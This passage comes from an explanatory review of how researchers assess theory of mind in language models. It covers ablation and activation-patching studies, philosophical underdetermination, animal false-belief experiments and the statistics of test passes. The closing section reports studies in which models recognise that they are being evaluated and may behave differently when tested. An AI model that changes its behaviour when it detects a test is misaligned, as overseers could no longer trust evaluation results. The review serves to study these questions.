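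The paper concludes that gains on static tests often fail to carry over to interaction, but most of the methods produced little gain on the static tests. GPT-4o rose from 49.0 per cent to between 50.7 and 52.0 per cent on one theory-of-mind benchmark, a change that would probably be too small to notice in conversation even if the benchmark were perfectly valid. Reinforcement learning provides a better test of the claim, because it raised Llama from 60.5 to 80.6 per cent on another benchmark. That version did no better on the practical tasks overall, and participants ranked it first less often than any other version, including the unaltered one. The training may have taught Llama to solve that kind of puzzle without improving its understanding of people. To show that the benchmark itself has little predictive validity, researchers would also need to compare many models whose scores differ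 for reasons other than this training.

Counselling ratings and user preferences are also limited because people may like a reply that misreads their situation. Google Research's framework *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants*, published in November 2026, addresses this by simulating the whole situation. One simulated agent has a hidden motive and interacts with several others, one of whom represents the user. The simulated user then describes what happened, from their own point of view, to the assistant being evaluated, which has to infer the motive. Because the researchers assigned the motive, they know the right answer, whereas nobody does when a real user complains about a colleague. But the simulated user may leave out the crucial detail, so a fair evaluation would also give the assistant a full record of events, to separate poor inference from missing information. Finding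 out whether the assistants that do best in these simulations also give people better advice would require a further study with real users.

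## Looking inside the model with methods from neuroscience

The criterion in computation matching is how a model arrives at its answers, and a test score gives little evidence of that. When a model's parameters are public, researchers can record its internal activity while it processes a story about Sally, change that activity, and see whether the answer changes. They have borrowed much of the method from brain research, where scientists ask a similar question about people: whether someone answers a false-belief question with machinery specialised for thinking about minds or with machinery that handles any outdated information.

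### Beliefs against photographs

A localizer is a contrast between target and control items that picks out the parts of a brain or model that respond to one kind of task. The best-known localizer for theory of mind compares false-belief stories with false-photograph stories. In a false-belief story from Tsvilodub and colleagues, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out, and the question is where he will look first. In one of their false-photograph stories, a transit agency prints a bus schedule and then moves a departure to an hour later, and the question is what the old printed schedule shows. ("Photograph" here includes maps, signs and other records.)

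Both stories require the reader to keep outdated facts separate from current ones, but only Tom's story is about what someone believes. If the stories are otherwise well matched, any difference in brain activity should come from thinking about a mind. Volunteers read such stories in a scanner that tracks blood oxygen, and researchers mark the areas in each person's brain that respond more to the stories about beliefs.

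Sahin and colleagues summarise results showing that the right temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the right ear, responds substantially more to false beliefs than to the same content in a photograph, map or sign. The standard interpretation is that this region belongs to a system specialised for mental states. Tsvilodub and colleagues note that stories about economic games and moral intent have also activated it, which suggests that its response is not specific to Sally-Anne plots.

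This interpretation depends on how well the stories match. If belief stories also put more strain on memory, the region could be responding to that. Alicia Callejas, Gordon Shulman and Maurizio Corbetta raised this possibility in a 2011 paper on whether the contrast tests theory of mind or working memory. It is also unclear what the region computes. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which the region's activity patterns reflected what a person believed, but not whether the belief was true. A region that only detected false beliefs would show the opposite pattern.

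### From brain areas to units in a model

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the localizer method to language models. A model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. Each place in that list counts as a unit. LLaMA-3-8B, for example, has 32 layers with 4,096 units each, or 131,072 in total. The procedure has five steps:

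1. Give the model the target and control stories and record the activity of every unit.
2. For each unit, use a t-test to compare its activity on the two kinds of story.
3. Select the units with the largest differences, usually the top 1 per cent.
4. Set the activity of these units to zero, which researchers call ablation, and test the model again.
5. Do the same with an equal number of control units and compare the damage.

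The t-test divides the difference between the two averages by its uncertainty:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is a unit's average activity on one kind of story, s is the standard deviation and n is the number of stories. Suppose a unit averages 0.8 on belief stories and 0.5 on photograph stories, with a standard deviation of 0.4 on both. With 10 stories of each kind, t is 0.3 / 0.179, or about 1.7, which could easily arise by chance. With 100 of each, t is 0.3 / 0.057, or about 5.3.

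AlKhamissi and colleagues first looked for units that respond more to sentences than to strings of made-up words, and found them in every model they tested. After they ablated the top 1 per cent of these units, models that had correctly continued "The quick brown fox" produced gibberish, while ablating random units mostly did no harm.

The theory-of-mind localizer was much less successful. It used 10 false-belief and 10 false-photograph stories, which are enough to find the relevant areas in a human brain. In 4 of 10 models, ablating the selected units lowered performance on Sally-Anne questions more than ablating random units did. The other 6 showed no clear difference.

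One possible reason is that 10 stories are too few for so many units. Even if no unit in LLaMA-3-8B distinguished beliefs from photographs, about 6,500 would pass an uncorrected t-test at the 5 per cent level by chance, and a researcher who took the top 1 per cent would select 1,311 units. The models were also fairly small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and the researchers used only one theory-of-mind benchmark.

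A drop in a model's theory-of-mind scores after ablation is hard to interpret without a check on its language ability. A model that loses its language units cannot understand the question, so it fails every written test. Brain research largely avoids this problem because people with damage to the brain's language areas can often still reason about other minds.

The choice of control units also matters. Random units may include some that the task needs, which makes the comparison stricter, while the units that respond least to the contrast may not matter for any task. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) uses both kinds of control in a follow-up with 11 language models and 5 that also accept images.

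### Four localizers and twenty models

Tsvilodub and colleagues wanted to know whether models use the same mechanisms for theory of mind and pragmatics, which the correlation they found between the two scores had not settled. They took items from earlier brain-scanning studies and had GPT-5 write 100 new ones for each type of story, or 1,400 in total. These made up four sets, which they call localizer suites.

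| Suite | Target items | Control items |
|---|---|---|
| LatentBeliefs | False beliefs; unfulfilled or unstated desires | Outdated records; descriptions of people and things; hidden mechanical causes |
| CommunicativeIntent | Deceitful and ironic remarks | Literal and meaningless remarks |
| GameBeliefs | Why a player in a money game acted as they did | How much money the player ends up with |
| MoralIntent | Someone knowingly puts another person in danger | Someone accidentally harms themselves |

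For each suite, the researchers selected units whose activity differed significantly between target and control items, up to 1 per cent of the model. As controls, they selected an equal number of units that responded least to the contrast. They did this in 20 open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using eight localizers, including several combined and stricter versions. They made six predictions about the effects of ablation. The estimates below are averages over all models and localizers. A positive number means that the damage was in the predicted direction, except in the fifth row, where they predicted no damage.

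| Prediction about ablating the selected units | Estimate | 95% interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lowers theory-of-mind scores | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 | Supported |
| It lowers them more than ablating control units does | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 | Supported |
| It lowers pragmatics scores | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 | Supported |
| It lowers them more than ablating control units does | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 | Supported |
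| It does not lower scores on general language tests | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 | No clear drop |
| It lowers pragmatics scores more than language scores | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 | Failed |

The four positive results are smaller than they look. Ablating the control units did about three quarters as much damage to theory of mind as ablating the selected ones (0.19 against 0.25). If the estimates are in log-odds, as is usual for this kind of regression, a model that starts at 70 per cent accuracy would lose between 5 and 6 percentage points. Only about 1 of those points would be specific to the selected units.

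The last two rows concern discriminant validity. The researchers found no clear damage to language, but the interval is wide enough to include a drop as large as the one in pragmatics. Comparing pragmatics and language directly is the better test, and it failed. The selected units may therefore matter for language in general, at least in part.

The effects behind these averages also differ widely between localizers. With GameBeliefs, ablating the selected units damaged theory of mind and pragmatics more than ablating control units did, by 0.49 and 0.50 respectively. With the basic version of LatentBeliefs, the extra damage was 0.27 and 0.22. With MoralIntent and CommunicativeIntent, ablating the selected units did slightly less damage than ablating the controls. When GameBeliefs is excluded, the average extra damage falls to about 0.01 for both abilities. GameBeliefs is also the only one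 of the eight localizers for which ablation clearly damaged general language.

CommunicativeIntent should have been the best localizer for pragmatics, since it uses irony and deceit. It may have failed because the model had to label each remark as literal, deceitful, ironic or meaningless. The target and control items always had different labels, and the selected units were concentrated in the last layers, so those units may have reflected the word the model was about to produce.

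MoralIntent shows that a localizer can be reliable without being valid. Units selected using 90 per cent of its items nearly always distinguished target stories from control stories in the remaining 10 per cent. The units respond consistently to some difference between the two kinds of story, but ablating them did not specifically impair social reasoning.

In 13 of the models, Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested entity tracking, in which the model reads what each of several boxes contains and must say what is in one of them. For most localizers, ablation harmed entity tracking at least as much as it harmed theory of mind and pragmatics. It harmed performance on analogies less. The researchers suggest that theory of mind and pragmatics rely on shared mechanisms for entity tracking, in addition to social reasoning. But because the damage was so similar, the results can be explained without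 assuming that the ablated units do anything specifically social.

### Damage from very few parameters

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked at individual parameters instead of units. They estimated how much each parameter affected a model's errors on false-belief stories and the matching true-belief controls, and left out parameters that were important for predicting ordinary text. They replaced the remaining sensitive parameters, sometimes only 0.001 per cent of the model's parameters, with an average value. In 13 of 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, average accuracy on Kosinski's stories fell by between 6 and 23 percentage points. Changing random parameters did not cause a similar drop.

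The same changes made the models worse at repeating a passage word for word, and most of them worse at a general-knowledge exam. Wu and colleagues trace the damage to rotary position embedding, which these models use to represent how far apart words are. In Jamba, a model that does not use this method, they found no parameters that clearly lowered the score when changed. In a news release from Stevens Institute of Technology, Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, says that models use patterns for tracking positions to form internal "beliefs". The results could also be explained by the changes simply making the models worse at reading.

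The study has two further weaknesses. The researchers tried up to 25 settings for each model and reported the one that lowered the theory-of-mind score most, which exaggerates the effect. The lower score also did not always reflect worse reasoning about false beliefs. Llama 3 8B Instruct improved from 87.5 to 96 per cent on stories about a mislabelled container, but fell from 41 to 17 per cent when the character had looked inside. The change seems to have pushed the model towards answering with the label in every story.

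### How a model keeps track of who knows what

Ablation can show that a model needs certain parts for a task, but not what those parts do. A more informative method is to run the model on two slightly different stories, copy some of its internal activity from one run into the other, and see how the answer changes. A hypothesis about the mechanism often predicts a particular wrong answer, which makes it much easier to refute than a prediction that scores will fall.

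Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used this method on three open-weight models, the largest with 405 billion parameters. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes a container holds. The researchers propose that the model finds the answer in three steps:

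1. As it reads the story, it tags each character, container and drink with its order of appearance. Alongside the representation of "coffee", it stores the tags for Carla and her container.
2. When the question mentions Carla and her container, it matches copies of their tags against the stored ones. This retrieves the tag "second drink".
3. It uses that tag to look up the word "coffee".

The researchers call each lookup a lookback. To test this account, they wrote another version of the story in which Carla comes first and pours tea, then copied the model's activity at the end of that prompt into its run on the original story. If the activity represented the word "tea", the model should answer "tea". If it represented the tag "first drink", the model should answer "beer", the first drink in the original story and the wrong answer for both versions. In Llama 3 70B, copying from layers 34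 to 52 consistently produced "beer". Copying from layers after 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases, because the model had already looked up the word by then.

When a story states that Bob can observe Carla, the model seems to create another tag that links what Carla knows to Bob. The evidence about this tag's effects is less complete.

These experiments make it unlikely that the three models answer such stories purely from memory. But most of the mechanism would work equally well for tracking boxes and their contents. Only the link between seeing and knowing is specifically about minds, and the stories state outright who can see whom. The stories also leave a character who sees nothing ignorant, rather than with a false belief like Sally's. However, Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism extends to BigToM, a benchmark that includes false beliefs.

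### Beliefs, photographs and Python code

Sahin and colleagues tested directly whether a model's machinery for false beliefs is specific to beliefs. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and repeated some of the analyses with Gemma-2-27B-it. Their prompts came from three domains:

- **Belief:** Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on. Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane, either out of her sight or while she watches. Where would she go to find it?
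- **Photograph:** A photographer takes a picture of the truck before or after Bob moves it. Where does the picture show it?
- **Code:** A Python program contains a list called `a`, whose item at position 1 is "R". The program creates `b`, either as a separate copy of the list or as a second name for the same list, and then changes the item in `a` to "S". What is at position 1 in `b`?

In each domain, something either keeps the old information or reflects the change. Alice may have an outdated belief, the photograph may show the old street, and the copied list still contains "R". Sahin and colleagues call this "divergence".

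The researchers measured the role of each attention head, a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Qwen2.5-14B has 1,920 heads, 40 in each of 48 layers. To separate divergence from the answer, they used pairs of stories with the same answer. In one story, the truck moves from Elm to Juniper without Alice noticing, so she would look on Elm. In the other, it moves from Juniper to Elm while she watches, so she would again look on Elm.

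They then took one head's output at the end of the first prompt and put it in place of the same head's output in the second. If the head represents "Elm", the answer should stay the same. If it represents that Alice's information is out of date, the model should shift towards the truck's old location in the second story, which is Juniper. The head's score is

score = (J − E after the swap) − (J − E before the swap)

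where J and E are the model's raw scores, or logits, for Juniper and Elm. If J is 8 and E is 12 before the swap, and 9 and 10 after it, the head's score is (9 − 10) − (8 − 12) = 3. Other pairs of prompts changed the answer but not the divergence, or changed both.

The heads with the greatest effect on divergence were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and those with the greatest effect on the answer were in layers 36 to 46. When both changed, the heads' scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the sum of their scores from the two separate experiments. The model therefore seems to determine whether the information is outdated and then use this to retrieve an answer.

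To compare two domains, the researchers correlated the scores of all 1,920 heads in one domain with their scores in the other. A high correlation means that the same heads matter in both.

| Domains compared | Heads for divergence | Heads for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief and photograph | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Belief and code | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Photograph and code | 0.85 | 0.72 |

For divergence, beliefs resembled Python lists even more than they resembled photographs. Memorised Sally-Anne stories can't easily explain this. But the correlations call for some caution, because most attention heads have almost no effect in any domain, so a few strong ones largely determine the result. A small group of heads that mattered only for beliefs would hardly lower the correlation.

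### Transferring a signal between tasks

The same heads could still do different things in different domains, so Sahin and colleagues also tested whether the heads' signals were interchangeable. They chose 22 heads that mattered for divergence in the belief stories. For each head, they calculated the average difference in its output between prompts with and without divergence. They then added this difference, called a steering direction, to the head's output while the model processed prompts from another domain, and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the wrong answer. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the effect of that domain's own direction.

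| Prompts | Direction from beliefs | Direction from photographs | Direction from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photograph | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

A signal taken from photographs changed answers about beliefs slightly more than the signal taken from beliefs did. Random directions of the same size served as the baseline, and shuffling the directions among the 22 heads nearly eliminated the effect. The belief signal transferred less well to code, where it had only about a third of the effect of code's own signal, so the domains share only part of the signal.

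In the stories, the outdated location is always mentioned first, so a head that seems to represent divergence could instead represent "first location". The Python programs allowed the researchers to separate these two explanations. The outputs of the divergence heads differed mainly according to whether the list was a copy, and swapping them still had an effect when the correct answer was at the same position in both prompts.

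How the divergence signal leads to the answer is less certain. On false-belief stories, the later heads normally direct more attention to the truck's old location than to its new one. When the researchers subtracted the divergence signal, the heads attended more to the new location, but the model still answered correctly 94 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent before. Adding the signal to true-belief stories reduced accuracy more, from 93 to 64 per cent. Attention to the two locations is probably only one of several routes to the answer.

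The study does not rule out processing that is specific to beliefs. The researchers changed activity only at the end of the prompt, after the model had processed the sentences showing that Alice missed the move. To infer her belief, the model has to connect seeing with knowing, whereas for the Python list it has to interpret the copy command. These earlier steps could use different mechanisms even if both feed into the same signal. In Qwen, 49 heads had a statistically significant effect on divergence in beliefs and only 19 in photographs, so at least 30 reached significance for beliefs alone. Some of these may be specific to beliefs, but the belief experiment also used more prompts and had a lower threshold.

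Sahin and colleagues did not test desires, intentions or beliefs about beliefs. Only one person's belief matters in each of their belief stories, so the model never has to keep two people's outdated beliefs apart.

### Whether the shared machinery is social

Tsvilodub and colleagues interpret their results as suggestive evidence that models have "social world models", or representations of mental states that they use across tasks. Sahin and colleagues found a mechanism that works just as well for a photograph. Both could be right about different parts of the model, but a general mechanism for handling divergence from the facts could also explain much of what Tsvilodub and colleagues found. An ironic remark conflicts with the facts, much as an outdated belief does, so a model could use the same mechanism for both without representing anyone's mind.

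The LatentBeliefs suite does not rule this out. At least half of its target items involve something that no longer matches the facts, compared with a quarter of its control items. A unit that responds to any outdated information would therefore be more active on the target items and could pass the t-test. Tsvilodub and colleagues also used a stricter rule, designed to select units that distinguish every type of target from every type of control. With this rule, the extra damage to theory of mind fell from 0.27 to 0.14. The drop is consistent with some of the original units not being specifically social, although the results for the two rules did not differ reliably.

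Evidence also suggests that language models have separate machinery for social reasoning. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, covering language, formal reasoning (including code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. In one social item, someone either takes credit for another person's work or helps with a flat tyre, and the model predicts anger or gratitude. For each task, the researchers identified the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the greatest estimated effect on the answer. Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9 per cent of these neurons on average, compared with 3 per cent for tasks in different domains.

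When Han and colleagues disrupted the neurons for one social task, accuracy fell by 7.9 per cent on other social tasks and by 2 per cent in other domains. Social reasoning was therefore separate from the other domains, but the social tasks relied less on one another's neurons than the tasks within any other domain did. Within formal reasoning, the corresponding drop was 32 per cent. Differences in vocabulary are unlikely to explain the separation, because in GPT-2, which represents the meanings of social and physical words but cannot solve the reasoning tasks, only language was separate from the other domains.

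The two studies measured different components, which may explain why Han and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the strong overlap that Sahin and colleagues found between beliefs and code. Attention heads move information between tokens, while the neurons that Han and colleagues studied process it at each token. A model could use the same heads to select outdated information in a story and in a program, but different neurons to interpret it. Sahin and colleagues also isolated one step in closely matched problems, while Han and colleagues compared whole tasks.

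The comparison with people is also difficult because the false-photograph contrast removes whatever beliefs and photographs have in common, so it can reveal specialised brain areas but not shared ones. Sahin and colleagues used a method that can detect shared machinery, and they found it. People may also have a general mechanism for divergence alongside the specialised region. The only difference shown so far between the two models and people is that nobody has found the specialised part in the models.

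### An experiment that could separate the two accounts

Both research teams used Gemma-2-27B-it, so it would be a good model for a direct test. Researchers could ablate the units that Tsvilodub and colleagues found with GameBeliefs and LatentBeliefs, and then ask questions that involve a mind, a divergence, both or neither. The two accounts make different predictions:

| Question | If the units are social | If the units track divergence |
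|---|---|---|
| Where does Alice think the truck is, if she missed the move? | Worse | Worse |
| What will Alice order, given what she likes? | Worse | Unchanged |
| What does Camila want when she mentions that the puppy needs to go out? | Worse | Unchanged |
| Where does a photograph taken before the move show the truck? | Unchanged | Worse |
| Where is the truck now? | Unchanged | Unchanged |

If the ablation hurt performance only on the question about Alice's false belief, the units would be specific to false beliefs. If it hurt performance on all five questions, it would have damaged reading or entity tracking. The questions would need to be about equally difficult for the intact model, because any damage is likely to show first on the hardest ones. Ablating the divergence heads that Sahin and colleagues found would be a useful comparison. If this had the same pattern of effects as ablating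 the units, the case for a general mechanism would be much stronger.

The experiment would still depend on ablation, which is crude. Setting hundreds or thousands of units to zero can put a model into a state that never occurs in normal use, so some of the damage may come from the disruption itself. Replacing a unit's activity with its average, or with its activity on a matched prompt, is less disruptive. A lack of damage is also hard to interpret, because other parts of the model may be able to do the same job.

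Tsvilodub and colleagues based their test items on stories that had worked in brain-scanning studies, but nobody has scanned people reading the 1,400 versions that GPT-5 wrote. The researchers compared the wording of the old and new stories statistically and found that most types of story were similar. Similar wording does not establish that the new stories would activate the right temporoparietal junction, so units in a model that respond to them cannot yet be called counterparts of that region.

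All these methods require access to a model's internals, so outside researchers can use them only on open-weight models. The models that Tsvilodub and colleagues and Sahin and colleagues examined were released in 2023 and 2024 and had to answer without first writing out their reasoning. A reasoning model may write "Alice did not see the truck move" and then retrieve that fact from its own text when it answers. To find the mechanism it uses, researchers would have to trace its activity through all of that text, whereas Sahin and colleagues changed activity at a single token.

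## What behaviour cannot settle about a closed model

With a closed model such as GPT-5, outside researchers cannot swap the output of an attention head or set a unit to zero. They can only send it stories and read its replies. Philosophers use the term "underdetermination" for cases in which the available evidence fits more than one explanation, and the argument that test scores are such a case runs as follows:

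1. Any test has a finite number of questions, and different internal processes can give the same answers to all of them.
2. To claim that a model can work out what people believe is to claim more than that it gave those answers. Under behaviour matching, the claim also covers questions that nobody has asked yet. Under computation matching, it covers the process that produces the answers.
3. Passing the test therefore does not settle whether the claim is true.

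The first step is hard to reject, because someone could always write a program that stores the right answer to every question on a given list. The second follows from what people ordinarily mean by an ability, since a pupil who can recite twenty products from memory may not be able to multiply. But the argument shows only that a pass doesn't settle the matter. A pass can still be good evidence, and most of the disagreement is about how good it is.

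### A machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines programmers who list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies all make sense. To give the replies a consistent personality, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its next line. After each further sentence from the judge, it does the same with the conversations that match the whole exchange so far.

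This machine would reply sensibly to anything, including a question about Sally's marble. Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever reply in advance. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. We can't judge the man's own ability from these games, even though they are brilliant.

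Block wanted to refute a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says, so his lookup machine only has to be logically possible. The number of possible conversations is an obstacle to building one. Block considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. At 100 sentences an hour, that gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. A model with a trillion parameters has only 10¹² of them. A language model that copes with long, unfamiliar conversations is therefore not looking them up whole.

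However, storing the answers to a few hundred published stories is easy. Block also describes a smaller machine that combines some stored conversations with a "bag of tricks". The tricks come from an early chatbot by Joseph Weizenbaum, which searched for words such as "father" and replied with a stock phrase. This hybrid is closer to what sceptics suspect of language models, which may have memorised the plot of the Sally-Anne story and respond to the word "thinks".

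*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that his machine lacks intelligence because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not because of its internal processes. Even if that is right, a short test could miss the behaviour that shows the machine lacks intelligence.

Block thinks a system can be intelligent without processing information as humans do. He imagines Martians who trade with people, write for their journals and enjoy their films, but turn out to have very different psychological mechanisms. He thinks it would be chauvinism to conclude from this difference that they aren't intelligent. In his view, some processes rule out intelligence, but no single process is necessary for it. This standard is weaker than computation matching, which requires a human-like process. A researcher would only have to show that the model doesn't get its answers in a disqualifying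 way. Block gives no general account of which ways are disqualifying, beyond saying that his machine's processing lacks "richness".

### Reading minds or reading behaviour

Researchers who study animals face a practical version of the same problem. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* describes experiments in which a subordinate chimpanzee watches someone hide food and is more likely to approach it later if a dominant chimpanzee did not see it being hidden. The subordinate may understand that its rival doesn't know about the food. Or it may be following a rule about behaviour, such as "leave food alone if a dominant animal was facing it".

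Povinelli and Vonk (2003) argue in *Chimpanzee minds* that the data do not require us to conclude that chimpanzees reason about what others know, and that more experiments of the same kind will not help. Penn and Povinelli (2007) developed the argument further. A chimpanzee cannot observe another animal's knowledge, so it has to infer it from cues such as open eyes, posture and barriers. A simpler animal could predict behaviour directly from those cues and act in the same way.

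The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed the "goggles test" to get round this problem. An animal tries on two pairs of goggles that look the same except for their colour, and finds that it can see through one pair but not the other. It then meets someone wearing one of the pairs. Nothing in the wearer's behaviour shows whether they can see, so the animal has to draw on its own experience with the goggles.

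*Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, 2019) combined this idea with a false-belief task. One group of apes learned that a barrier was see-through from close up, while another learned that it was opaque. Both groups then watched the same video, in which a man went behind the barrier while someone else moved an object. The apes that had learned the barrier was opaque were more likely to look towards the place where the man would wrongly search. According to Kyoto University's *Apes are shown to rely on self-experience to anticipate others' actions* (2019), the researchers planned further tests of explanations that don't involve mental states.

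Other species do not necessarily pass. Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024), in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, tested 92 pet dogs with two coloured tunnels, one containing a clear screen and the other an opaque one. In the first experiment, 23 of 32 dogs went first to the clear tunnel when they wanted to watch the experimenter, so as a group they remembered which was which, but they did not use this knowledge to judge what the experimenter could see. The test shows that an animal can respond well to people's eyes and posture, as dogs do, without being able to project its own experience onto someone else.

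Critics can also explain the apes' success by inventing a new rule about behaviour. A contributor to the *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly* calls this a fatal flaw in the critics' position, since they can invent such a rule for nearly any result. In *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, Andrews finds that Povinelli and Vonk's criticism also applies to an experiment they proposed themselves. She suggests testing whether animals look for an explanation when someone behaves oddly, rather than whether they can predict what someone will do.

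A system could also have something between rules about behaviour and a full theory of mind. Butterfill and Apperly's *minimal theory of mind* would let an animal or infant track what others have perceived, and pass many false-belief tasks, without representing beliefs as such. A language model that passes the same tasks could be doing something similar.

### Why the explanations are not equally likely

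A set of answers may fit endless explanations, but these needn't be equally plausible. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* discusses a proposal by psychologist Andrew Whiten that helps to choose between them. Suppose an animal responds to five cues that a rival has seen some food, and each cue affects four kinds of behaviour. Separate rules would require 5 × 4 = 20 links between cues and behaviour. An animal that first works out whether the rival has seen the food needs only 5 + 4 = 9. It should also adapt faster, because learning a sixth cue should change all four kinds of behaviour together.

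Well-chosen tests can make one explanation much more likely than another. By Bayes' rule, a result multiplies the odds between two explanations by the ratio of its probability under the first to its probability under the second. Suppose a researcher thinks a model is equally likely to track beliefs or to always name an object's original location. Both explanations predict success on an ordinary false-belief story, so a pass leaves the odds at 1 to 1. If the chance of passing a true-belief version is 90 per cent under the first explanation and 10 per cent under the second, a pass moves the odds to 9 to 1. The 192 balanced passages discussed earlier rely on this kind of contrast. But the calculation compares only explanations that somebody has thought of.

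A defender of behavioural tests can also point out that people judge one another by behaviour. If a friend's words and actions suggest that she has guessed about the surprise party, people accept that without scanning her brain, so it may seem unfair to require more than behavioural evidence for a model.

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, reply that the validity of a test depends on background assumptions about the test-taker. People share a biology and a course of development, so someone who knows how they reach their own conclusions has some reason to expect that others reach theirs in a similar way. As independent evidence, they mention that theory of mind appears early in children, applies specifically to agents and can vary independently of general intelligence. These facts are about people, so they don't support the same inference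 from a model's answers, and similar evidence about models may be necessary.

The reply is persuasive, although the separation from general intelligence is less well supported than the reply suggests. The adult test scores Navarro collected correlated at least as strongly with intelligence scores as with one another. Block's Martian example also suggests that shared biology is not essential, given enough other evidence.

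None of this shows that models lack the ability. *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI*, a position paper, describes human-level scores as "behavioral mimicry", but answers that fit more than one process cannot show that the process is mimicry. *Understanding Large Language Models* similarly warns against inferring that a model has merely memorised patterns because its training objective is simple, such as predicting the next word.

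### What 300 correct answers show

For some purposes, the process behind a model's answers hardly matters. A company that wants a model to answer customer complaints may only need to know how often the model will misread a customer, and the company can estimate that from a sample.

Suppose a model answers 300 newly written questions without a mistake. If it fails on a proportion p of such questions, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, a researcher sets this probability to 5 per cent:

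(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

With 95 per cent confidence, the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions.

| Independent questions, all answered correctly | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

This is a strong result, but a failure rate just under 1 per cent would still allow nearly 10,000 mistakes in a million conversations. The result also holds only for independent questions from the same source, so it would not apply to the CogToM task with 300 questions built from five examples. If a model treats all versions of an example alike, 300 correct answers amount to five observations, and the failure rate on new examples could be as high as 45 per cent.

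A test can also leave out something that occurs in ordinary use. Suppose 5 per cent of real customers are sarcastic, the test contains no sarcasm, and the model misreads sarcastic customers 40 per cent of the time. If it fails on 1 per cent of the others, its overall failure rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 3 per cent. Adding more questions from the same source would not reveal the failures on sarcasm.

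### Changes that outsiders cannot see

The calculation also assumes that the model stays the same. The developer of a closed model can change its parameters, hidden instructions or safety filters without changing its name, so a score applies only to the version tested on a given date. Researchers can repeat a test to look for changes, but small ones are hard to detect. If a model's accuracy is around 90 per cent and each test uses 300 fresh questions, two scores can differ by nearly five points by chance.

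Reusing questions makes the comparison more precise, but lets the developer train on them. Hu and colleagues call an update "training away" if it corrects a model's answers to the questions it got wrong without changing how it solves such problems.

Suppose a model correctly answers questions about 400 of 500 published stories, and its developer then trains it on the 100 that it failed. If it learns only those answers, its score on the published stories rises from 80 to 100 per cent, while its score on fresh stories from the same source stays at 80 per cent. This gap reveals the problem only the first time researchers use the fresh stories, because running the test sends those stories to the developer too. Hu and colleagues therefore argue that new items do not solve the problem, and recommend testing open models that nobody can alter between tests. That is good advice for studying how language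 models work in general, but testing open models does not establish what a particular closed model can do.

Outsiders usually can't tell whether training away has happened, because they don't know what is in the training data. Even the developer may find this hard to check. Millière and Buckner note that a paraphrased test item can escape a search for matching text.

A model's written reasoning can help explain a mistake, as it did with Claude's answer about Adu's flower. But developers of closed models may withhold the reasoning or show only a summary. Even the full reasoning may omit something that affected the answer, so it is better evidence of what the model considered than of what it ignored.

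### When the model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of it in 2025. They showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model acted as an agent.

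Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *EvalDetectBench* with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models. They also chose the question wording separately for each model, because wording that works well for one can work badly for another. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of three companies did best, although Anthropic's newer models were also from larger product lines, so the trend is not purely due to time.

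Part of this success may come from recognising writing styles. When Li and colleagues had six models judge one another's real conversations, which model had written the replies explained 11 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's conversations as most like real use. Li and colleagues correct for this only in part.

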